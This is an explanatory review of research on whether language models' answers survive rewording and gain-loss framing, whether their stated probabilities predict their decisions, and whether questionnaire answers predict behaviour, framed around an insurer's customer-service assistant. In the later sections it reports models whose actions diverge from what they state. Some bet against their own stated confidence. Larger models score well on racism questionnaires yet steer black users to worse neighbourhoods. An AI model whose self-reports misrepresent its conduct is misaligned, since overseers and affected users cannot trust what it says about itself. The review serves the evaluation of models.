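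Making a model's answers less random doesn't necessarily make them less dependent on wording. Jiang and Zhai trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers about relations other than front-behind, such as "older" and "heavier". After training, the model gave the same answer to an identical front-behind question 94 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. Agreement between the two wordings of the question rose less, from 57 to 73 percent. Chance explained most of the disagreement between wordings before training, but little of it afterwards.

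Running a model at temperature zero, where it always picks the likeliest word, doesn't solve the problem. If a rewording lowered the probability of an answer from 51 to 49 percent, it would barely change how often the model gives that answer at ordinary settings, but at temperature zero it would reverse the answer every time. The insurer should test its assistant at the temperature it will use with customers.

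### Requiring every version to be right

Some evaluators count a case as solved only if the model answers every version of it correctly. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to nine openly available models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model has to classify the problem as a matter of court procedure. Each case had, on average, about 33 multiple-choice versions and 63 yes-or-no versions.

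On individual multiple-choice questions, the models' average accuracy ranged from 48 to 60 percent, but they answered every version of a case correctly only 1 to 35 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy ranged from 52 to 61 percent, and no model answered every version of any case correctly.

These drops look dramatic partly because the rule gets stricter as the number of versions grows. A model that answers each of 63 questions correctly 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get all of them right only 28 percent of the time. The actual errors were far from independent. On multiple-choice questions that suggested a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B got every version right in 51.5 percent of cases, compared with about 1.5 percent if its errors had been independent. It answered some cases correctly in every wording and failed repeatedly on others.

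Many of the versions are also different questions with different answers, not paraphrases. Some ask "This is not a courts question, correct?", and English speakers may answer yes or no to that and mean the same thing. Others ask whether the problem is a courts question "based on" a fact that doesn't support that conclusion, and count "no" as correct even though the problem is a courts question. The zeros for yes-or-no questions are therefore poor evidence that rewording confuses the models.

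Kim and colleagues asked some multiple-choice questions in three ways that differ only in phrasing, such as "Is this A?" and "This is A, right?". Requiring all three answers to be correct lowered scores by only 3 to 9 points, as long as the questions named the same option. Changing the named option had a much larger effect. Most models scored 55 to 62 percent on a neutral question, 70 to 90 percent when the question named the right option, and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. Customers seldom ask neutral questions, so an assistant tested on "Does the policy cover this?" may do worse when a customer wrongly assumes they are covered and writes "I'm covered for this, right?".

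Current models do much better on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across a family.

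Most of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time. The questions in a family can also differ in more than phrasing, since the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to an assistant that reads only text. The exam is therefore good evidence that the best models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks, but it does little to show that rewording causes them.

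### Gains and losses in advice

Researchers can detect a framing effect in a choice with no correct answer if two descriptions of it are equivalent. A 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of not succeeding are equivalent because each implies the other. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used such pairs in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer rights. They asked seven models whether someone should, for example, start a treatment or make an investment, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

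The advice differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of cases. It switched between yes and no in only 0.6 percent, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". Most often, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and answered no when it read the chance of failure. The next most common change was from yes to uncertain. Describing the chance of failure therefore mostly made the advice more cautious. The risk ratings the models gave with their advice also rose, by 0.54 on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20 percent, but by only 0.11 when it was 80 percent.

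These changes would matter to the insurer even though outright reversals are rare, because passing a question to staff is much like answering "uncertain".

Chance explains little of the effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three models. Two runs with the same wording gave different advice 7 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for runs with opposite wordings. But because the models ran at temperature zero, some of the changes may come from small shifts in nearly balanced decisions.

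Stating both probabilities reduced the rate of changed advice from 34 to 7 percent, about the level expected by chance. This is unsurprising, since the two prompts hardly differ once both give the probabilities of success and failure. The remedy is still useful, because an insurer can state both figures in its instructions. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and base their advice on them reduced the rate only to 23 percent.

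Any rewording may change some choices, so a framing effect should be larger than the effect of a plain paraphrase. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas and three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Retelling a dilemma to stress the values behind one option changed 36 to 47 percent of choices on average, while paraphrases changed 18 to 22 percent. Describing an option more vividly changed 9 to 17 percent, no more than the corresponding paraphrases, which changed 11 to 19 percent.

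The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of stressing values. The retellings always favoured the option the model had first rejected, while the paraphrases favoured neither. Some retellings also changed the content. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently.

### Looking up more before choosing

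In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether a chance to read more before deciding weakens framing effects. They adapted a classic problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. The safe option saves 200 for certain, and the risky option has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the safe option as 400 people dying for certain. Three other scenarios replaced the people with money, equipment or forest.

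Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards on topics such as the options' costs, timing and side effects, with a limit of two, three or four cards. The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
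| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Each figure compares about 120 runs per wording, so random variation between runs largely averages out. Each description of the safe option mentions only one part of the outcome, but the two are equivalent once the reader knows that 600 people are at risk. The large gaps without cards are therefore good evidence of framing effects in these models.

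It is less clear that information reduced the gaps. Most of the card details counted against the risky option, so they could push a model towards the safe one under either wording. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all its gain-worded runs, with or without cards. In the loss-worded runs, its share of safe choices rose from 38 percent without cards to 96 percent with four, so the gap had to shrink because nearly every choice was the same. An experimenter would need cards that favour neither option to distinguish this effect from a real gain in consistency.

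Two other features of the design could have narrowed the gaps. The prompt's format differed between the condition without cards and the others. One card also described outcomes as saved while another described them as lost, so a model that opened both read both frames, as in the remedy Zhang and colleagues tested. GPT-4o-mini's gap was still larger with four cards than with none, so giving an assistant access to more documents doesn't reliably protect it from framing.

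### A vote described in two ways

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found one of the largest effects of wording, using an imaginary vote by all of humanity. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of the voters choose B. One prompt describes the outcome for the individual, with guaranteed survival for choosing A. The other describes the outcome for the group, in which "everyone will survive" if more than half choose B.

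The researchers gave each prompt 20 times to 82 models, at a low temperature. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of runs with the first prompt and 68.8 percent with the second. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. Claude models declined to answer in over a quarter of the runs, but when they answered, they always chose A with the first prompt and B with the second. DeepSeek models changed least, with their rate of choosing B rising from 25 to 35 percent. Differences this large over so many runs are very unlikely to be due to chance.

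The equivalence of the prompts is harder to defend. Wang and Zhang list the outcomes for each choice and conclude that they match, but each prompt leaves some outcomes for the reader to infer. In the first, the reader must infer what happens to people who choose B if at least half do so. The second mentions only the deaths of those who choose B if A wins, so the reader must infer that those who choose A are safe. The prompts also differ if there is an exact tie. The first implies that those who choose B survive, whereas the second doesn't specify what happens to them. A tie among billions of voters is too unlikely to matter, but the missing guarantee of safety for those who choose A may matter.

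Even if the outcomes are the same under both wordings, it can be rational to change one's choice. Everyone survives if all choose A or if all choose B, so a voter who cares about other people has to guess what they will do. If the first prompt makes A the obvious choice and the second makes B look like the responsible one, a voter who expects others to read the same prompt has reason to choose A under the first and B under the second. The experiment shows that wording can reverse a model's choice, but not that the model's choices are inconsistent.

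This problem would not arise in the insurer's case, because the right decision about a ticket doesn't depend on what other assistants decide. Nor does it arise with Smolin and Wilder's three ways of stating the same payoffs, since no other player is involved.

### Games with numbers and without

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when the payoffs of a decision become more explicit. The benchmark contains 1,535 scenarios in which two parties choose at the same time, such as rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Many are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both refuse than if both cooperate. Mutual refusal is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither party can gain by changing its choice alone.

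The original scenarios describe the outcomes in words. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game called Chicken, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff for the two parties fell by 10.6 points. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium in 91 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma games. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, since the overall share of outcomes with the highest total payoff varied by only about 1.6 points across five repeated runs of a sample of the original scenarios.

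These versions are not equivalent, however. The words convey that an arms race is worse for both states than mutual limits, but the numbers add how much worse. Removing the story also removes the civilians the weapons might kill, and that risk may be a good reason for a model to choose differently. The result therefore isn't evidence of inconsistency, but it does show that testing payoff reasoning with bare numbers can give a misleading forecast of how a model will choose in a realistic story.

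Cobben and colleagues also shuffled the options in 180 coordination scenarios, in which both parties do well only if they pick the same option. The average success rate was 85 percent with the original order and 10.5 points lower with random orders. The rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped by only 3 to 6 points.

Shuffling the options doesn't change their meaning, but in this game their order can carry useful information. Two players who can't communicate may both sensibly pick the first option, as long as they see the options in the same order. If shuffling gives them different orders, that strategy stops working. An assistant working alone would have less reason to favour the first option, so this test can't show how much of the loss comes from a bias that would matter in that setting.

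### Whether stronger models are steadier

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that framing effects fade. It tested 20 models on choices between gambles and found two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to maximising expected payoff, and the order of the options and gain or loss framing hardly affected them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were sensitive to both. Among open models, those trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the first group and their ordinary counterparts into the second, which suggests that this training causes the difference.

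The study used only three pairs of gambles, and its test of gains against losses differs from the others. For each model, Ge and colleagues calculated

consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

where P(gain) and P(loss) are the shares of runs in which the model picks a particular option. A model scores 1 if it always takes that option when the prompt speaks of gains and always rejects it when the prompt speaks of losses. This makes sense only if the payoffs themselves change sign. Suppose one option is 60 dollars for certain and the other is a 70 percent chance of 100 dollars. A model that maximises expected payoff takes the gamble, which is worth 70 dollars on average. If the same amounts are losses, it takes the certain loss of 60 dollars.

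Losing 60 dollars is a different outcome from winning 60 dollars, so a cautious person could choose the certain amount both times without contradiction, yet would score 0. The measure therefore rewards maximising expected payoff as much as ignoring the frame. The high scores of reasoning models show that they calculate when given the figures, but not that their choices stay the same when one outcome is described in different ways.

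The evidence that reasoning helps is more direct for questions with correct answers. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the same line questions at several levels of reasoning effort. Without reasoning, its answers to the original and reworded versions agreed 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the identical question was repeated. With medium effort, these rates rose to 98.4 and 98.8 percent, so rewording caused almost no more disagreement than repetition did. However, the model wrote about two thirds more reasoning text before answering the reworded questions.

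The improvement had a limit. For lines of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort answered 94 percent of the original versions correctly, but only 65 percent of the reworded ones. The researchers mixed the two phrasings differently in these questions, so length may not be the only cause. Insurance tickets rarely contain that many relevant facts, but the result shows that a model can pass a rewording test on short questions and fail it on long ones.

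The results for advice are less reassuring. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the wording changed GPT-5's advice in 33.4 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 32.6 percent, although both are reasoning models. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller conversational model, was 29.2 percent. Rates ranged from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. In the smaller test with conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was lower, at 14.1 percent. None of the gain-loss experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so current rates may be lower.

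The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ in what a model can calculate. A gamble with stated payoffs has an expected value, and a reasoning model that works it out no longer needs to rely on how the gamble is described. Most of the advice scenarios gave a probability but didn't fully specify how good success or how bad failure would be, so a model couldn't calculate the best choice and the wording could still affect its advice. If this explanation is right, the insurer can make a reasoning model's answers more consistent by giving the costs of a wrong answer and of a colleague's time as figures. If it described those costs only in phrases such as "avoid serious mistakes", its assistant would be in much the same position as the models giving advice.

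## Whether probability judgements predict decisions

Even if the insurer states its costs as figures, its assistant has to combine them with a probability estimate. Suppose the assistant says there is a 30 percent chance that the policy excludes the father's illness. The insurer would like to use this number to predict what the assistant will do under any instructions. Smolin and Wilder ran the most direct test of such predictions so far. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

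They took 500 cases from each of three domains, and each case depended on a yes-or-no fact that the model wasn't given. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, including age and blood pressure history, and decided whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and decided whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and forecast whether one group of participants would average a higher result than the other.

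Each case had 16 prompts. Three called for an estimate of how likely the fact was, as a number, one of five ranges, or a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 called for a decision. Of these, 12 specified the payoffs or the probability required to act, and one left the model to judge when acting was worthwhile. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

### One number behind sixteen answers

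Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single unobserved number, z, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. They interpret z, which runs from 0 to 1, as a degree of belief. For each decision prompt, the chance that the model acts (a = 1) depends on z:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln(z ÷ (1 − z)). The researchers estimated α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Without this kind of restriction, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would mean little. They also assumed that the probabilities a model states scatter around z, which puts z on the same scale as those probabilities.

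A model's effective threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time, where logit(z) equals −α ÷ β. A larger β makes its behaviour change more sharply there. With a threshold of 20 percent and β at 1 (α = 1.39), the model acts 31 percent of the time when its belief is 10 percent and 80 percent of the time when its belief is 50 percent. With β at 4 (α = 5.55), those rates are 4 and 99.6 percent, which is close to a strict threshold rule. The strongest models came close to such a rule, while the weakest had flatter and noisier curves.

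The researchers fitted the formulas on about four fifths of the cases. On the rest, they inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

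Adding a second unobserved number, or allowing more flexible curves, brought no detectable improvement. A model's answers about a case therefore seem to reflect a single judgement. If a separate readiness to act also varied from case to case, adding a second number should have helped.

### Three descriptions of the same payoffs

Of the 12 prompts that specified when to act, four gave a probability threshold, four offered a bet and four gave the relative costs of two mistakes. Let p be the chance that a patient has kidney disease. A bet that wins r points if the patient has it and loses one point otherwise is worth p × r − (1 − p) on average. This is positive when

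p > 1 ÷ (r + 1)

If missing a case is r times as bad as a false alarm, not screening has an expected loss of p × r and screening has an expected loss of 1 − p. Screening has the lower expected loss when p is greater than 1/(1 + r), which is the same threshold as before. Smolin and Wilder set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

The three descriptions are equivalent only for someone who cares only about the average payoff. A cautious person might decline a bet at 2 to 1 on an event with a 40 percent chance, yet follow an instruction to act when the chance is above 33.3 percent. Smolin and Wilder therefore don't call every difference between bets and thresholds irrational.

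To predict decisions under a description that the formula had not been fitted to, they replaced the separate values of α and β with one pair for all three descriptions:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(t))

Here t is the threshold that the instructions imply. The researchers fitted this formula to two of the descriptions and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with the three domains. A final test combined the two, using both a new description and a new domain. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

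This is strong evidence that, at least in the best models, probability judgements still predict decisions when the scenario is reworded. But the predictions used the model's own answers about the same case. A general score for estimating probabilities wouldn't have been enough, so the insurer would have to question its assistant about each ticket.

### Stated probabilities and shifted thresholds

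Because asking fifteen questions per ticket would be expensive, Smolin and Wilder checked how much they could predict from one stated probability. They measured performance by how far concordance exceeded 0.5, the value expected from guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 percent of the performance they got from all the other answers. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would give at least 0.86. For weak models, it was a considerably worse substitute.

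A model's stated probabilities can rank its decisions correctly but still poorly predict the threshold at which it switches from one action to the other. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required to act under an equivalent description. In the strongest models, such shifts in threshold had largely disappeared, and the thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

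Concordance doesn't detect a shifted threshold. Suppose an assistant's stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and it acts on every ticket above 40 percent and none below, although its instructions imply a threshold of 20 percent. Concordance is perfect because every ticket it acts on has a higher stated probability than every ticket it doesn't, but it makes the wrong choice on the fifth of tickets between 20 and 40 percent. An insurer that knows of the shift can correct for it, but has to test the assistant with the instructions it will use in practice to find it.

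The calculation also works in reverse when the instructions mention no payoffs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's stated probabilities with its choices to estimate the costs that best explain those choices. If the insurer's assistant passes a ticket to a colleague whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake at more than 10 percent, it behaves as if a mistake cost ten times as much as the colleague's time.

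### Different reasoning in different runs

High concordance could have an uninteresting explanation. Almost any competent model will give an elderly patient with high blood pressure a high probability of kidney disease and recommend screening. A simple rule based on age might then also predict the decisions, without using the model's judgement.

Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder provides evidence against this explanation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through 30 cases from each domain without stating a probability. For each case, they saved five passages of reasoning and had the model continue from each one five times, this time stating a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. If the 25 probabilities for a case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two that follow the same reasoning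 will typically differ by about 10 points, and two that follow different reasoning by about 14.

The researchers then continued from 20 saved passages per case with all 16 prompts. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a large margin. Both comparisons used the same case facts, so a rule based on age could not produce this difference. Answers from a different passage still usually had some predictive value, as expected if much of the judgement comes from training.

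This complicates the advice to record a judgement and a decision in separate sessions. The two sessions may contain different reasoning, which would make the link between judgement and decision look weaker than it is within a single run. The branching method avoids this problem. If the insurer can save its assistant's reasoning about a ticket, it can request a probability in one copy and a decision in another, so that the copy used for the decision never contains the stated probability.

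### Bets against a stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker link between confidence and action. They first measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs.

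If a model gives an event a 70 percent chance and the market price implies 80 percent, the model should bet against the event, because by its own estimate the event is overpriced. Pal and colleagues counted how often the models bet on the side that their stated confidence favoured. No model did so more than 79 percent of the time under any condition, and the GPT models often bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

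Differences between runs can't fully explain why the bets matched the models' stated confidence less than half the time. Random bets would match about half the time, so the lower rate suggests that some other pattern drove the bets. Each model's betting directions were also stable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between two different payoff rules. Adjusting estimates towards the market is not a sufficient explanation either. If a model moves its estimate part of the way from 70 percent towards a market price of 45 percent, the estimate is still above 45, so the same side remains the better bet.

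Most of the models are also unlikely to have failed because they can't handle bets. In a simpler test with a fair coin, six of the seven always bet on the correct side. The models had difficulty when they had to estimate the probability of an uncertain event themselves and compare their estimate with the market's.

Pal and colleagues ran two further experiments. In the first, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relation was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In the second, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they defended the answers they were confident about. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

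The last result may reflect the measure of confidence more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's decisions. On average over four sets of questions, Gemini kept 61 percent of its correct answers when challenged and only 27 percent of its wrong ones. GPT-4o kept 77 percent of its correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. Gemini therefore distinguished better between its right and wrong answers when deciding which to keep, even though its decisions matched its measured confidence less closely. The averages are rough because Gemini made very few mistakes on one of the four sets.

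Pal and colleagues also compared consistency with calibration, the score evaluators normally use to judge a model's confidence. Consistency's correlation with calibration averaged 0.17 across their experiments, compared with 0.51 for accuracy on the task. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.17 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.82. Calibration may therefore still be useful for predicting consistency, but these figures are no reason for the insurer to rely on it.

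### Information missing from the number

A model's decision may reflect information about a case that its stated probability leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. For example, a model might give each patient in a group a 30 percent chance of heart disease. If that probability reflects all the information the model used, the patients it diagnoses with the disease should be no more likely to have it than the rest of the group. If they are more likely to have it, the decisions contain information that the stated probability doesn't.

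The researchers applied the test to four models and four medical tasks, obtaining probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the patient's true condition beyond what the probabilities provided, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15 percent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

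Rising probabilities clearly moved a model's choices in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to do so in only one. The other six results were compatible with a consistent direction but too weak to confirm it.

Noise may explain part of the missing information. If a model's stated probability varies from run to run, a decision from another run is a second rough reading of the same judgement and adds information. Smolin and Wilder reduced this noise by inferring z from all 16 answers. The information left over in the decisions of highly capable models then averaged less than 5 percent on their scale, which differs from the one used by Yamin and colleagues. Their estimate of z also included the decision under test, which would make the leftover information look smaller.

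### Following the rules of probability

A model's probabilities can also conflict with one another. Suppose a model estimates that 30 percent of patients like this one have a certain symptom, and that the chance of disease is 50 percent with the symptom and 10 percent without it. Its estimate of the chance of disease before anyone checks for the symptom should then be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10, or 22 percent. An estimate of 35 percent would break a rule of probability.

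Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models often broke such rules in ways that resemble human errors. More recently, Yamin and colleagues found larger inconsistencies in models' probabilities on their medical tasks than in those of a simple statistical predictor. No model was consistently the best, and models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well didn't necessarily follow the rule.

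According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often fail to add up to 100 percent, or change when the same event is described differently. Within one conversation, stronger models are mostly coherent. An evaluator who asks for each probability in a new conversation will therefore find more contradictions than one who asks for them all in the same conversation.

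Another rule, Bayes' rule, governs how a probability should change with new evidence. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds that the policy excludes an illness are 1 to 4, and a doctor's letter is three times as likely to exist if the policy excludes the illness, the letter raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways models can take in evidence. Some produced nearly the changes that Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut.

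The shortcuts often led to better results on the task than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are partly wrong, so applying Bayes' rule correctly to those assumptions carries the error into the result. A test of whether the assistant obeys the rules of probability may therefore be a poor guide to how well it decides, and a probability that breaks those rules could still predict what the assistant will do.

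### Models, measures and tasks

Differences in the models' general capability explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder used the same cases and measures for all nine models, and the more capable models tended to be more predictable. Their best models are also newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested. But the GPT models bet less consistently than some less capable ones, so capability can't explain all of the disagreement.

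Whether a model reasons before answering seems to matter at least as much. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models 200 cases from 20 datasets, with eight descriptions of the payoffs. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. When they reasoned in writing first, this fell to between 5 and 8 percent for three models, but the others remained unreliable. Smolin and Wilder always asked for reasoning, whereas one of Pal and colleagues' confidence measures came from a single-letter answer.

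The study of small models also found that stating the payoffs distorted the models' estimates of the facts, before they made any choice. When the models answered directly, their estimates shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. An assistant with this fault might judge an illness more likely to have been ruled out because a mistake would have serious consequences. Further training greatly reduced the fault, but less so in unfamiliar subjects. Training also improved the decisions, although 16 to 43 percent still contradicted the stated probability when models answered directly and the payoffs were described in a wholly unfamiliar way.

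Studies that ask for a probability and a decision together tend to find closer agreement between the two than studies that ask for them separately. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. For each contract, a model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. All the models' decisions roughly maximised expected benefit, given the chances they stated. They still chose badly because they overestimated their chances. The researchers selected the contracts so that a model would succeed at half of them, yet every model predicted a higher rate, even after seeing its own failures.

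Barkan and colleagues' experiment also shows that the link between confidence and choice can change during a session. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those it was offered, although its stated chances of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. A threshold that the insurer estimated from the first tickets of the day might be wrong by the tenth ticket.

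Even after allowing for all this, the tasks probably still differ. Smolin and Wilder asked about facts in the world, such as whether a patient is ill, and neither option required the model to withhold an answer. The insurer's assistant has to judge its own reading of a policy and sometimes decline to reply. The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never declined. The insurer therefore has better grounds for predicting whether its assistant will treat an illness as covered than whether it will pass a doubtful question on.

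Smolin and Wilder also tested only single-shot decisions, in which the model received the facts, chose once and faced no consequences. They call other kinds of task an important subject for future work, and Wilder writes in *do llms have beliefs* that much remains to be done in more complicated settings. At work, the assistant can search for the policy, read an earlier message and reconsider, so a probability it stated before the search may no longer apply when it sends the reply.

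## Whether stated values and measured tendencies predict actions

The assistant can use clear payoffs to decide when to pass a ticket on, but no set of instructions covers every trade-off. The insurer may not have specified how firmly to contradict a customer or how much advice to volunteer. The assistant's behaviour then depends on its propensities. The insurer can measure these by asking the assistant to describe itself, for example by rating its agreement with "I tend to refer questions I am unsure about", or by giving it choices and inferring its propensities from what it picks.

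### Questionnaires written for people

Asking a model about its values takes less work than observing its actions, and psychologists already have questionnaires for this. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three tests designed to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. A typical item is "Women are too easily offended", which the model rates on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

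The researchers paired each test with a task in which the same attitude could affect what a model does. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they called themselves white or black. For moral values, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who works badly. One model couldn't follow the instructions for these tasks, which left 16 models.

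The tests were moderately reliable. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models changed their answers about as often as a group of 144 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. On the sexism test, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86 percent of its answers and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent. The scores also correlated with one another much as they do in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47).

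The test scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters contained the most stereotyped language. Larger models within a family tended to score better on the racism test while recommending worse neighbourhoods to black users. The gap in neighbourhood quality rose from 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the largest.

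Chance can't explain the racism result, because the gap ranged from 0.01 to 3.21 across models, while repeated runs of the same model typically differed by about 0.15. Model size might explain it. A model can steer users by race only if it can link neighbourhoods to racial groups, and the smallest model, whose gap was near zero, may not have been able to do so. Larger models are probably also better at identifying which questionnaire answers are acceptable.

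The letter task is also flawed because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her" is the female equivalent of both "him" and "his", so grammar raises the scores of letters about women. The sexism result is therefore weaker evidence than the racism result, but anyone who had used the racism test to choose a model for housing advice would still have been badly misled.

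Comparing survey answers only with other survey answers can't reveal this kind of failure. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had four older models complete a survey about product recommendations on Amazon, and concluded that the answers generally had predictive validity. But the outcome being predicted was a stated intention to buy, which the models rated in the same survey with their earlier answers in view. A model that stays consistent with its earlier answers will pass such a test regardless of what it would do when shopping.

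### Values endorsed and values chosen

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares how ten language models and 47 people answered a values questionnaire with the actions they chose in specific situations. The questionnaire covers ten basic values, including security, benevolence and achievement. The situations came from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, and the researchers had two language models write actions that reflected each value. Each question offered four actions, each reflecting a different value. When the researchers named a value, experts picked the matching action 91.3 percent of the time.

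Each model or person had two profiles of ten numbers, one for how strongly they endorsed each value and one for how often they chose actions reflecting it. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

These correlations are across the ten values, not across models or people. They indicate whether the values a model rates highly are also the ones it acts on, but not whether a model that endorses security more than other models do also chooses it more often. With only ten points, they are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the study doesn't establish that models are less consistent than people.

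The models' choice profiles also correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, so there were hardly any differences for a ranking of the models to predict. An evaluator could forecast a tenth model's profile far better by copying the profile of any of the other nine than by asking the tenth about its values.

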